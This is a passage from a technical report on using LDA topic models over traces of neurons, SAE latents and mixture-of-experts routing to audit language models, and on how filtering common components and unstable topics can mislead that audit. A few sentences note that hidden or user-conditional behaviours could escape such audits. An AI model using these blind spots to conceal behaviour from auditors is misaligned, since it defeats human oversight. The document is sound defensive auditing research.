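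The number of groups is weak evidence by itself, since random word lists gave nearly six groups each, about as many as some sets of GPT-2 neurons. But the groups from real neurons were more coherent. For the words that neurons promote, average coherence was between 0.11 and 0.14, compared with 0.06 for random lists.

Superposition also raises a mathematical difficulty for topic models. Topics are identifiable if unlimited data would single out one correct set of them. *When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues, 2013) shows that topics are not identifiable in general if they outnumber the words in the vocabulary and the model ignores word order. For instance, if the example with p and q had three topics, one for p, one for q and one for the pair, a trace with equal counts of p and q could come from the third topic alone or from a mixture of the first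 two.

Their negative result covers models that let topics be correlated in any way. LDA's Dirichlet prior is more restrictive, and they note that related work has shown that LDA is identifiable. This helps only if the system's functions combine as the prior assumes.

Anandkumar and colleagues also found that topics that outnumber the words can be identifiable if each topic persists for at least two consecutive words, uses few words, and uses a sufficiently different set of words from the others. With a vocabulary of p words and topics that persist for n words, the number of identifiable topics can grow in proportion to $p^n$. A function in a language model may well stay active over several tokens, so an auditor who keeps the order of the trace could use this result, but would need a model other than standard LDA, which ignores word order.

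### Experts with unrelated roles

Experts are much larger than neurons, so one might expect them to take on more functions. Lasy and colleagues, who developed RouterInterp, contrast two accounts of what experts do. Under the first, each expert specialises in one coherent domain, such as medical text. Under the second, which they call superposed specialisation, each expert handles a collection of narrow and unrelated subjects. Their test was the count of meaning clusters among each expert's 20 latents, which they also ran on OLMoE:

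| | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|
| Prediction for a single-domain expert | 1 |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
| Random assignment | About 16.6 |

The last figure is $50\times(1-0.98^{20})$, the expected number of different clusters among 20 random draws from 50 clusters of equal size. If the real clusters differ in size, the chance figure is lower and the experts are closer to random than they look. An expert devoted to medicine might have latents for anatomy, diseases and procedures in different clusters, so a score somewhat above 1 would be compatible with a single broad domain, but a score of about 11 is hard to explain this way.

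One randomly selected expert in gpt-oss-20b serves several functions. The router uses it for bruises and other injuries, for electronic parts such as diodes, for the endings of brand names, and for code and mathematical notation.

Lasy and colleagues then had a language model describe each expert from example passages grouped by latent. A second language model used each description to predict whether the router had chosen that expert in new passages. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if most predicted uses are correct and most actual uses are predicted.

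| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Method from *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of each expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The RouterInterp descriptions are informative, since predicting that every expert is always in use would score 0.26, but they are far from complete. With one of the two sets of latents tried on gpt-oss-20b, slightly more than half of the predicted uses were wrong.

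*The Expert Strikes Back* takes the opposite view, that experts specialize in narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. In its own tests, the descriptions of most experts scored above 0.8. However, the expert was in use in half of the test passages, so always predicting "in use" would have scored 0.67.

The two studies also chose their examples differently. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes each expert from the passages where it adds most to the model's internal state, while RouterInterp uses passages spread across many latents. An expert could have one dominant function and many minor ones, in which case both descriptions would be partly right. An auditor should worry more about the minor functions, since a hidden behaviour could be among them.

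### Why training might produce this

Lasy and colleagues give two arguments for superposed specialisation. The first is that functions running at the same time interfere with each other if they share components, so training favours combining functions that rarely occur together. For example, bruises and diodes seldom appear in the same passage, so they are good candidates for sharing an expert.

The second argument concerns load balancing, a part of training that penalises uneven use of the experts. A small batch of training text covers few subjects, so to use all the experts evenly, the router has to spread tokens about one subject over many of them. Each expert then ends up handling parts of many subjects.

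The second argument depends on batch size. It seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contained four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects. It also can't be the whole explanation, because in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), the router spread tasks diffusely over the experts even when training had no load-balancing penalty.

If interference determines which functions share an expert, those functions will usually appear in different traces and alongside different components, which LDA handles best. But if load balancing spreads one function over many experts, LDA may split it into several topics.

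### Communities of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Evidence for more orderly groups comes from Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Mutating Expert Compression*. These researchers at the chip company AMD were looking for ways to make mixture-of-experts models smaller. They measured which experts the router chooses together in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, using 13 collections of text. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

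$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability that expert i is active on a token, and $P(i,j)$ is the probability that experts i and j are both active on it. Suppose each expert is active on one token in 16. If both are active on one token in 256, as expected by chance, the value is 0. If both are active on one token in 64, the value is log 4 / log 64, or ⅓. The maximum is 1, for two experts that are only ever active together.

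Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the communities that the experts form as stable across the collections, but give no figure for the stability. Code and mathematics produce the most distinctive patterns, while ordinary web text stays close to the average over all collections. Deeper layers have more communities.

Experts in the same community do not seem to be copies of one another. How often two experts are used together correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.21) with how similar their weights are for the weights that control which inputs an expert responds to, and the correlation was close to zero for the other weights. Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that experts used together respond to similar contexts but compute different things. However, comparing weights directly can miss similarities, because two experts may contain much the same neurons in a different order.

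If the experts in a community compute different things, each may perform part of one function, which would make the community a functional unit. Alternatively, they may perform separate functions that the same text happens to require.

### How far the two findings agree

The two findings are largely compatible, because an expert can regularly activate with the same group of experts and still have many roles. For example, it may usually activate with one group on code and occasionally with another on medicine. Chakrabarti and colleagues assign each expert to only one cluster when they compress the model, so their clusters would show the first role but not the second. LDA could include the expert in a topic for each role.

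Other results support this mixed picture. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhou and colleagues found that about 16% of a layer's experts held 83% of the neurons specific to one group of text, such as Chinese or code. Those experts received a share of that group's tokens 26 percentage points higher than their share of other text. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that most experts in Qwen3 are barely specialized for any language or subject, while a small percentage are strongly specialized.

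Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. The RouterInterp results are for gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, and OLMoE, which has 64. In a model with 128, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert can have fewer functions. *The Expert Strikes Back* also found that experts were easier to describe in models that use a smaller fraction of them on each token. Running RouterInterp's cluster count on Qwen3-30B-A3B would show how much of the disagreement comes from the number of experts.

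### When a topic model could still separate the functions

Suppose the router uses experts e and f for injuries, and e and h for electronics. Expert e is used for both subjects, but f and h are each used for only one, so LDA can recover both topics from traces that each contain a single subject. If both functions instead use e and f in the same proportions, their traces are identical and no analysis of the counts will separate them.

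Lasy and colleagues suggest interpreting combinations of experts, or the paths that tokens take through successive layers, instead of single experts. The number of possible combinations gives some grounds for optimism. The router in gpt-oss-20b chooses four of 32 experts in each layer, which allows 35,960 combinations. OLMoE's router chooses eight of 64, which allows about 4.4 billion.

Counting experts over a whole prompt loses most of this information. If one token uses experts e and f and the next uses g and h, the counts are the same as if the first had used e and h and the second f and g. An auditor could preserve the difference by treating each pair of experts as a word. In OLMoE, each layer would then have 2,016 possible words, and each token would produce 28 of them. The table would be much larger and many pairs would be rare, so the estimates would need more data.

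Another option is to record the neurons inside each expert. Zhou and colleagues found that two samples from the same group of text agreed on which neurons mattered within an expert, as well as on which experts mattered. Agreement on neurons was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected from the number of important neurons in each expert.

*The Expert Strikes Back* also compared neurons in mixture-of-experts models with those in ordinary models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and programming languages. A single neuron from an expert usually indicated whether a concept was present more accurately than one from an ordinary model. The researchers searched every layer and every expert for the best result for each concept, so the comparison shows that some neurons have a clear main role but provides little evidence about the typical neuron.

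A developer could also train the model to keep its functions in separate components. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* adds a term to the training objective that rewards sending each task to its own expert. Most tasks then went mainly to one expert each, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. This method requires a list of tasks before training starts, so it would do little to separate functions missing from the list.

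## What happens when some components are active in every trace?

An omnipresent component is active in all or nearly all traces, like "the" in English text. In the five-trace example, component u makes up four of the ten occurrences in every trace. Both topics have to account for those occurrences, which is why u ranked first in each.

It also makes the two topics look alike. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical topics, 0 for topics with nothing in common) is 0.61 with u and 0.14 without it. Wu grouped topics into one category when their similarity exceeded 0.6. Under that rule, functions A and B would be grouped together because of a component that doesn't help distinguish them.

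### Scoring components by how many traces contain them

Wu removed omnipresent methods before running LDA, using a score adapted from text search:

$$\text{score}(m)=\log\frac{D}{D_m}\;\sum_d\frac{n_{dm}}{n_d}$$

Here D is the number of traces, $D_m$ is the number that contain method m, $n_{dm}$ is the number of calls to m in trace d, and $n_d$ is the total number of calls in that trace. The analyst discards methods that score below a threshold. Wu's example has three traces and four methods:

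| | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls in trace 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Share of calls in trace 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Share of calls in trace 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum of shares | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Traces containing the method | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Score (logarithm to base 10) | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0 |

Method m4 has the largest total share but a score of zero, because log(3/3) is zero. Any component that appears in every trace also scores zero, however much its count varies. In the five-trace example, the filter removes u but also s, which both functions use. Together, u and s make up 26 of the 50 occurrences. An auditor would then conclude that function A consists only of a1 and a2.

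The score is also fragile. If u were missing from T3 only, u would score 0.155 and a1 would score 0.133, so no threshold could remove u and keep a1.

In JHotDraw, the filter removed 9% of the recorded calls, but the share varied widely between use cases:

| Use case | Calls before filtering | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a rectangle | 7,889 | 15.6% |
| Draw a rounded rectangle | 5,040 | 1.2% |
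| Draw an ellipse | 8,493 | 13.8% |
| Draw a polygon | 10,769 | 16.8% |
| Draw a line | 4,253 | 1.5% |
| Move figures | 4,930 | 2.8% |
| Delete figures | 5,739 | 5.3% |
| Bring figures to the front | 11,078 | 13.4% |
| Attach web addresses | 10,356 | 2.2% |
| Create and edit text | 6,074 | 3.2% |

Drawing a rectangle and drawing a rounded rectangle are nearly the same task, and each had four scenarios. Yet the methods that the filter removed ran 1,232 times for the rectangle and 60 times for the rounded rectangle. The filter discards this difference whether it reflects something trivial, such as how far the user moved the mouse, or a real difference in what the program did.

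The filter also removes common methods, but LDA receives words in place of methods, so common words can remain. The word "draw" is still among the top five in seven of the 18 published topics.

This kind of filter works much worse on long prompts. In a layer where the router picks eight of 128 experts, an average expert is active on 6.25% of tokens. If its uses were independent across tokens, it would appear in 99.8% of 100-token prompts, and its score would be close to zero. Lasy and colleagues found that the router uses experts in roughly the same proportions across sources of text, so many experts probably do appear in almost every long prompt. For such traces, an analyst should measure how far a component's rate of use differs from its usual rate instead of checking whether it is present.

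### Stop-word lists

Text analysts usually delete common words, such as "the" and "of", using a prepared list of "stop words". This is safe because they already know these words reveal little about a document's subject. Nobody has an equivalent list for neurons, so researchers have to use frequency to decide what to remove. Zheng and colleagues, for example, dropped latents found in more than 90% of documents.

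Even in text, frequency is an imperfect guide to whether a word is meaningful. Wallach and colleagues note that "model", "data" and "results" are extremely common in machine-learning papers but still meaningful. They warn that stop-word lists made for one collection may remove such terms.

### Giving common components their own topic

Another approach is to keep the common components in the data but model them separately. When Girrbach and Akata describe their latents in words, they assume that each word has a 30% chance of coming from a background distribution, which is the overall frequency of every word. The topics then have to account only for the rest.

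This does little to lower the probability of a component like u. Fitting a topic to T1 and T2 by maximum likelihood gives u a probability of 0.40 without the background and 0.36 with it. The background has the same proportion of u as the traces do, so subtracting the background leaves that proportion almost unchanged. Girrbach and Akata also weight each word by the logarithm of its inverse document frequency, the same factor as in Wu's score. That weight is zero for u, so most of the reduction in u comes from this second step.

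A background topic can also emerge from LDA itself if α is allowed to differ between topics. Suppose there are three topics and every α is 0.1. Moving all 20 occurrences of u into the third topic makes the assignment about 60 times less probable than leaving them in the two function topics, because every trace becomes a mixture. If the third topic alone has an α of 1, the same move makes the assignment nearly 700,000 times more probable. (This doesn't guarantee a background topic. In such a small table, the third topic could take over function A instead.)

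Wallach and colleagues tested this on 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, without removing the stop words. With equal values of α, common words appeared across the topics, including one that began "a the carbon and gas to an". With unequal values, common words were grouped in a single topic with a high α, "the a of to and is in", and another topic was "carbon nanotubes nanotube catalyst".

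For an audit, a background topic is better than deleting the common components because it keeps them in the output, where someone can examine them. But it will tend to merge all the functions that are always running, since LDA cannot separate functions that always occur together.

### Correcting co-activation for popularity

Methods that group components by pairs have the same problem. A common measure of co-activation is the share of one expert's tokens that also use another. If an expert is active on 70% of all tokens, it will score about 0.7 with every expert whose activity is unrelated to its own. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) uses this measure on a set of openly documented mixture-of-experts models. In one of them, the highest score rises from 0.38 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 18, which could mean that experts work together more closely in deep layers or that a few of them are active on more tokens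 there.

The normalised measure that Chakrabarti and colleagues used on Qwen3 corrects for this. Applied to whole traces in the five-trace example, it gives these results:

| Pair | Share of the first component's traces that contain the second | Normalised measure |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 | 1 | 1 |
| a1 and u | 1 | 0 |
| a1 and b1 | 0.33 | −0.37 |

The correction distinguishes components that are associated with each other from a component u that is active in every trace. It also gives u a value of zero with every other component, so u belongs to no group and an auditor who reads only the groups will miss it.

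An analyst can't apply this correction directly to LDA because LDA works from counts rather than pairs. The closest equivalent is Andrzejewski and colleagues' score for ranking events, which ranks u lower when someone reads the topics but doesn't change the table.

### What the common components do

All of these remedies assume that common components are uninformative. That assumption is reasonable for someone sorting journal articles by subject but risky for an auditor. A program that behaves differently for a particular user has to check who the user is every time it runs. The method that checks this appears in every trace, so Wu's filter would remove it.

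*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined latents that are active unusually often, on more than 10% of tokens, in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers tested whether these latents reflect the model or are a by-product of training the autoencoder. They removed the latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, which produced far fewer frequently active latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, so the frequent activity seems to come from the model.

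Several of these latents have recognisable functions. Some track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or context, and some make words with a particular first letter more or less likely. Others help control how confident the model is. Ablating some of these changed the spread of the next-token probabilities much more than ablating 50 randomly chosen latents did.

Another group seems to track whatever the current text is about. In one text, a pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The researchers strengthened one latent or the other while the model wrote, and a second language model judged which latent's examples the result resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was undecided 2–5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when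 they came from other texts. A topic built on such latents would have no fixed subject for an auditor to name.

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the frequently active latents, and they think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer latents. Their results are a good reason to examine common components before discarding them, but don't show that every common component matters.

### The standing committee

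A January 2026 study examined how three mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, route questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The researchers sorted the subjects into nine areas and looked for experts that ranked consistently high in more than 80% of those areas. They call the resulting group in each layer a "standing committee".

In the highlighted layers, two to five experts receive between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight. Across all layers, the committees have one to five members and the lowest share is 14%. The highest share, 70.5%, goes to four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the router chooses six experts per token. If the router always chose those four and weighted all six equally, the four would receive 67%, so the result means that they fill most of the six places for nearly every token.

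The researchers then masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and shared its routing weight among the remaining experts. They tried eleven layers, including these:

| Masked layer | Experts masked | Their share of routing weight | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 52.0% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
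| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

In the three layers the study features, masking these experts cut the share of correct answers from 0.39 to between 0.12 and 0.03. Even in the least affected of the tested layers, the share fell to 0.19. If these experts are both active in every trace and essential, filtering out common components would remove the most important part of the model.

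There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion. The researchers recorded routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end in the same way whatever their subject, so similar routing at that point says little about how the model processes the subject itself. The committee also depends on how many experts the router may choose. When the researchers cut OLMoE's usual eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained, and with four, only 17%. (This objection is weaker, since the model was trained to use eight and may behave abnormally with fewer.)

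The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the masking test with one on equally active experts outside the committee, so any substantial disturbance to the layer could have caused the damage. In layer 19, for instance, redistributing the weight multiplies the influence of the remaining experts by about 3.4.

The pattern of damage supports this suspicion. Masking one expert with 22.1% of the weight in layer 21 did more harm than masking four with 66.3% in layer 3. Across the eleven layers, the harm follows depth much more closely than the committee's share of the weight. The scores are also strangely low. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time, but with layer 26 masked, only 5% of the answers given were correct. The model may have stopped producing answers in a usable form, in which case the scores would be little evidence of what the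 experts contribute to reasoning.

To address the worry about multiple-choice questions, the researchers repeated the search on 1,000 ordinary web texts in ten languages. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees. In the 14 layers they report, each committee had one to four experts and carried 12% to 66% of the weight. This is good evidence that a few experts dominate on other kinds of text too.

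However, they are mostly different experts. In those 14 layers, the committee for exam questions had 32 members, and only eight of them were also in the committee for web text, compared with about one expected by chance. An analyst who filtered out common experts would therefore remove different ones depending on the texts in the collection.

### Rarely used but critical experts

In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test on some of the same models. They looked in the early layers for experts with extremely large outputs and found three among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and two in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They then compared the effect of skipping these experts with that of skipping the same number of random experts, chosen either from the whole model or from the same layers.

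| | Qwen3-30B-A3B, school mathematics | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.6% | 55.0% |
| Without the "super experts" | 42.4% | 41.8% |
| Without random experts | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| Without random experts from the same layers | 89.6% | 55.1% |

When Qwen3 was set to reason at length before answering, its average score on five harder benchmarks fell from 69.4% to 4.0%, and it tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. The random experts are also not a control matched for how often experts are used. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that 18 to 30 of the 128 experts in each Qwen3 layer they measured receive almost no tokens, so some random choices would have removed nearly idle experts.

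None of the three super experts in Qwen3 is in the standing committees. They matter because of their effect at the first token of the text, where the router gives them exceptionally high scores. They produce huge activations there, which cause later layers to direct much of their attention to that token, and the model depends on this pattern. Skipping the experts cut attention to the first token by around 90%.

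These three experts are active on the first token of every prompt, so a trace of the whole prompt will always include them. Wu's score would then be zero for each, and the filter would remove the experts that Qwen3 depends on most. A trace of only the last token could miss them because it leaves out the first. How often an expert is active is therefore a poor measure of its importance.

### What to do with the removed components

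An analyst will often need to filter out components that are active in every trace, because LDA may otherwise give unreadable topics. The analyst should then investigate the removed components separately and publish a list of them, with each component's frequency and the share of all occurrences that the filter removed. Running LDA with and without the filter, or with unequal values of α, would show how much the topics depend on the filter.

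Using separate words for high and low activity, as in Hathway and Goodman's study of a mouse's brain, can restore some of the lost information to the table. With this change, s would add a "high" word to T5, where it occurs twice, and nothing to the other four traces. A component that is always active but varies in strength can then help to distinguish functions.

When a component is active in every trace, the analyst can look for other kinds of text on which it is inactive. A component that is active on every exam question may rarely be active on web pages. If there are no such texts, the traces contain no information about what the component does, and the analyst has to ablate it and compare the damage with the damage from ablating equally active components.

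Tests of the remaining topics also need a rule for handling the removed components. Shilov and colleagues excluded 17 "always on" neurons from their groups but left them running when they tested whether a group was sufficient. This is sensible, because switching off neurons the whole model relies on would make any group look inadequate. But a group that passes is sufficient only in combination with those neurons, so the auditor should list them when reporting the group.

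## Do the same topics come back when the analysis is repeated?

LDA can give different topics when an analyst runs it twice on the same system. In Hathway and Goodman's 100 runs on a mouse's neurons, some topics apparently came back every time and others in only a minority of runs. Topics can change for four main reasons:

- The random start. Gibbs sampling begins from a random assignment, and variational inference can settle on a different solution from a different starting point.
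- The order and sample of the traces. The LDA model ignores the order of the traces, so a change caused by reordering alone comes from the algorithm. A new sample changes the evidence itself. If only three traces exercise a function, a random half of the traces will miss all of them about one time in eight.
- The number of topics, K. A larger K may split a topic, and a smaller one may merge several.
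- Non-uniqueness. Two different sets of topics may fit the traces equally well, however many traces there are.

An auditor can test the effects of the starting point, the data order, the sample and the number of topics (K) by changing one at a time. If several answers are equally good, repeating the analysis may still not reveal this, because every run could settle on the same one.

### Matching topics from two runs

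Because the numbering of topics is arbitrary, an analyst has to pair them before comparing two runs. A simple method takes the most similar pair, sets it aside and repeats, which can go wrong. Suppose the similarities are:

| | Run 2, topic A | Run 2, topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, topic 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Run 1, topic 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The simple method pairs topic 1 with A, which leaves topic 2 with B, for an average similarity of 0.5. Pairing topic 1 with B and topic 2 with A gives an average of 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm always finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, found that the choice of method made little difference in their preliminary tests.

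They compare paired topics in three ways. The simplest is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of top components that two topics share by the number of different components in the two lists. If the top five are m1, m2, m3, m4 and m5 in one run and m1, m2, m3, m8 and m9 in the other, the topics share three components out of seven, so the index is 0.43. Rank-biased overlap also takes order into account and gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. Jensen-Shannon similarity compares the complete distributions P and Q through their average, M:

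$$\mathrm{JSS}(P,Q)=1-\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, all three measures run from 0 to 1.

These scores need a baseline, especially if some components are active in every trace. In the five-trace example, the topics for functions A and B have a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.35, largely because both contain u. An auditor should therefore check that a topic is much more similar to its match in the other run than to the other topics in its own run.

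### Different topics that fit the same traces

Suppose a system has three components and an auditor has so many long traces that the proportions in each are known exactly. In three of the traces, the proportions are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Each of these pairs of topics reproduces them:

| Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Share of topic 1 in the three traces |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |
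| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.375, 0.5, 0.625 |

The match also holds for every trace in between. If the first pair of topics has shares t and 1 − t, the trace is (0.2 + 0.4t, 0.6 − 0.4t, 0.2). If the second pair has shares s and 1 − s, it is (0.3 + 0.2s, 0.5 − 0.2s, 0.2). The two are identical when s = 2t − 0.5. As t goes from 0.25 to 0.75, s goes from 0 to 1, so both pairs can produce every trace in this range.

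The descriptions differ on what the system does. In the second row, one trace contains only topic 2 and another contains only topic 1. In the other two rows, every trace contains both topics.

LDA's prior determines which pair of topics it favours. If the traces are spread evenly over the range, the second pair's shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. The first pair's shares lie only between 0.25 and 0.75, and no Dirichlet distribution is limited to that range. With α set to 1 and enough data, LDA will therefore favour the second pair, even if the first pair describes the real functions. In that case, repeated runs would all return the same wrong topics.

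*Learning Topic Models* (2021) resolves the ambiguity by choosing the most compact set of topics that encloses all the documents. In this example, that set is also the second pair.

### Components that belong to only one topic

In an earlier paper also called *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) instead assume that each topic has an anchor word, which has a probability of at least p in that topic and zero in all the others. "Soccer" could be an anchor for sports. An anchor can be absent from most documents about its topic, but when it appears, the topic must be present.

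Anchors work because their frequencies show how much of each topic a trace contains. In the third pair above, component 1 appears only in topic 1, with a probability of 0.8. Its frequencies in the three traces are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and dividing these by 0.8 gives topic 1's share of each trace. Once the shares are known, the other probabilities in each topic can be calculated. The third pair is the only one that fits the traces and has an anchor for each topic, so assuming that anchors exist removes the ambiguity. LDA's prior leads to a different answer, and the traces cannot show which assumption is correct.

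Arora and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can recover the topics, within a chosen error, from enough documents. The number of documents that guarantees this grows with $r^6a^4/p^6$, where r is the number of topics and a is the ratio between the average shares of the most and least common topics. Halving p multiplies this number by 64. If the rarest function is ten times rarer than the most common one, the number is 10,000 times larger than if all functions were equally common. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that rare functions are the hardest to recover even when every topic has an anchor.

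Ordinary programs often have methods that could serve well as anchors, such as one that runs only when someone draws an ellipse. SmallWiki is an exception because its features call much the same methods with different parameters.

It is less clear whether neural networks have anchors. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (2015), each topic will almost certainly have an approximate anchor if the topics are independent draws from a Dirichlet distribution and the vocabulary is very large relative to their number. A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its vocabulary is large. But training doesn't draw functions independently, and superposition makes them share components.

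Experts are poor candidates because most of those that Lasy and colleagues studied had several unrelated roles. Neurons are better, since some of those that Zhou and colleagues studied were specific to one group of text. But those groups were broad, and a neuron specific to code may still serve many narrower functions within code. Latents are probably the best candidates, because SAEs are meant to find directions with a single meaning.

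A small β favours topics with few components, so the fitted topics can have exclusive components, which look like anchors, even when the system's functions have none. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (2016) gives a weaker condition for uniqueness that doesn't require anchors, but an auditor would still have to assume that the system meets it.

### Shuffling the documents

Agrawal, Fu and Menzies (2016), in *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?*, measured instability on text from software engineering. They ran LDA twice on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with the documents in a different order each time. They then compared the nine most probable words in each of 40 topics. Three topics had exactly the same nine words as a topic in the second run. For 21 topics, no topic in the second run shared more than five of the nine words. (Those counts come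 from their table. Their text gives the second figure as 25.)

They also define a score for several runs. In their example, LDA runs four times, and a topic's score is the proportion of runs in which the same five words appear together. The four topics from the first run score 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 1, and the median, 0.625, is the score for the whole model. The first run counts as one of the four, so a topic that appears in no other run still scores 0.25.

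With default settings, this score fell most sharply beyond five words per topic. Lists of ten words, which many papers publish, rarely reappeared with all ten words. Agrawal and colleagues changed both the document order and the random seed (the number that sets the random starting point) in these measurements, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

They then searched for values of K, α and β that make the topics more stable. The search starts with ten random settings and creates new ones by adding 0.7 times the difference between two settings to a third. For example, if K is 40, 30 and 20 in the three settings, the new K is 40 + 0.7 × (30 − 20) = 47. A new setting replaces an old one if its topics are at least as stable. The whole procedure takes three to five times as long as running LDA without tuning.

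On Stack Overflow, the search selected 27 topics. The median overlap between a topic and its closest match in a second run rose from 55% to 77%, and the lowest rose from 22% to 55%. Some of this improvement is expected because the search was designed to maximise stability. A model with only one topic would be perfectly stable, because that topic would be the overall frequency of every word. In a separate test, topics from the tuned models also made a document classifier more accurate, which is better evidence that tuning helps.

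### Choosing the number of topics

The automatic search that Dit and colleagues used to match use cases to code, called LDA-GA, does not aim for stability. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of settings, carries the best two into the next generation unchanged, and creates the rest by combining good settings and slightly altering some of the values. To score a setting, it puts each document in a group with the others that have the same largest topic. It then compares a, the distance to the farthest document in the same group, with b, the distance to the nearest document in another group:

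$$\text{silhouette}=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the document scores 0.75. Mixed traces tend to score badly. In the five-trace example, T5 will be far from some members of whichever group it joins, even if the topics are correct.

On most of their datasets, Agrawal and colleagues found that LDA-GA gave less stable topics than their own search and took 24 to 70 times as long. The best settings also differed between datasets, so they advise against reusing settings from another study.

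Grant and Cordy warn in *Estimating the Optimal Number of Latent Concepts in Source Code Analysis* that LDA groups unrelated pieces of code together if K, the number of topics, is too small, and separates related pieces if K is too large. They treat each method as a document and look for the K that best matches how programmers organised the code. For each K, they find the methods with the most similar topic proportions and count how many are in the same file or folder. A neural network has no files or folders, so an auditor could instead check whether prompts with similar topic proportions involve the same known task. This would favour a K that suits the tasks the auditor already knows about, which may be too small to separate tasks the auditor doesn't know about.

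Stability can also guide the choice of K. Magsarjav and colleagues generated collections from ten known topics and fitted LDA with between 5 and 20 topics. Agreement between runs usually peaked, levelled off or changed noticeably near ten. This signal was clear when the known topics shared no words, but weak when they overlapped heavily. Choosing K by coherence, a popular measure of how often a topic's top words occur near one another, tended to give too few topics when the known topics overlapped.

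They also tried 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 discussion groups. Agreement on the top ten words was highest near 20 topics, but agreement on the complete distributions was highest at 13, the smallest number they tried. The best number of topics therefore depends on how the analyst measures agreement.

### Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

When an analyst runs LDA on SAE latents, the topics may also change because the latents depend on how the SAE was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched latents between SAEs by each direction separately, and counted a latent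 as shared if both matches gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

Only 30% of the latents were shared in an SAE for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a smaller SAE for Pythia-160M, a small research model. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these latents still had good descriptions, so a good description is not evidence that a latent will reappear when the analysis is repeated.

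*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to its smaller SAEs and different activation function. In their own tests, agreement fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents on each token, agreed less than standard SAEs, which penalise activity instead.

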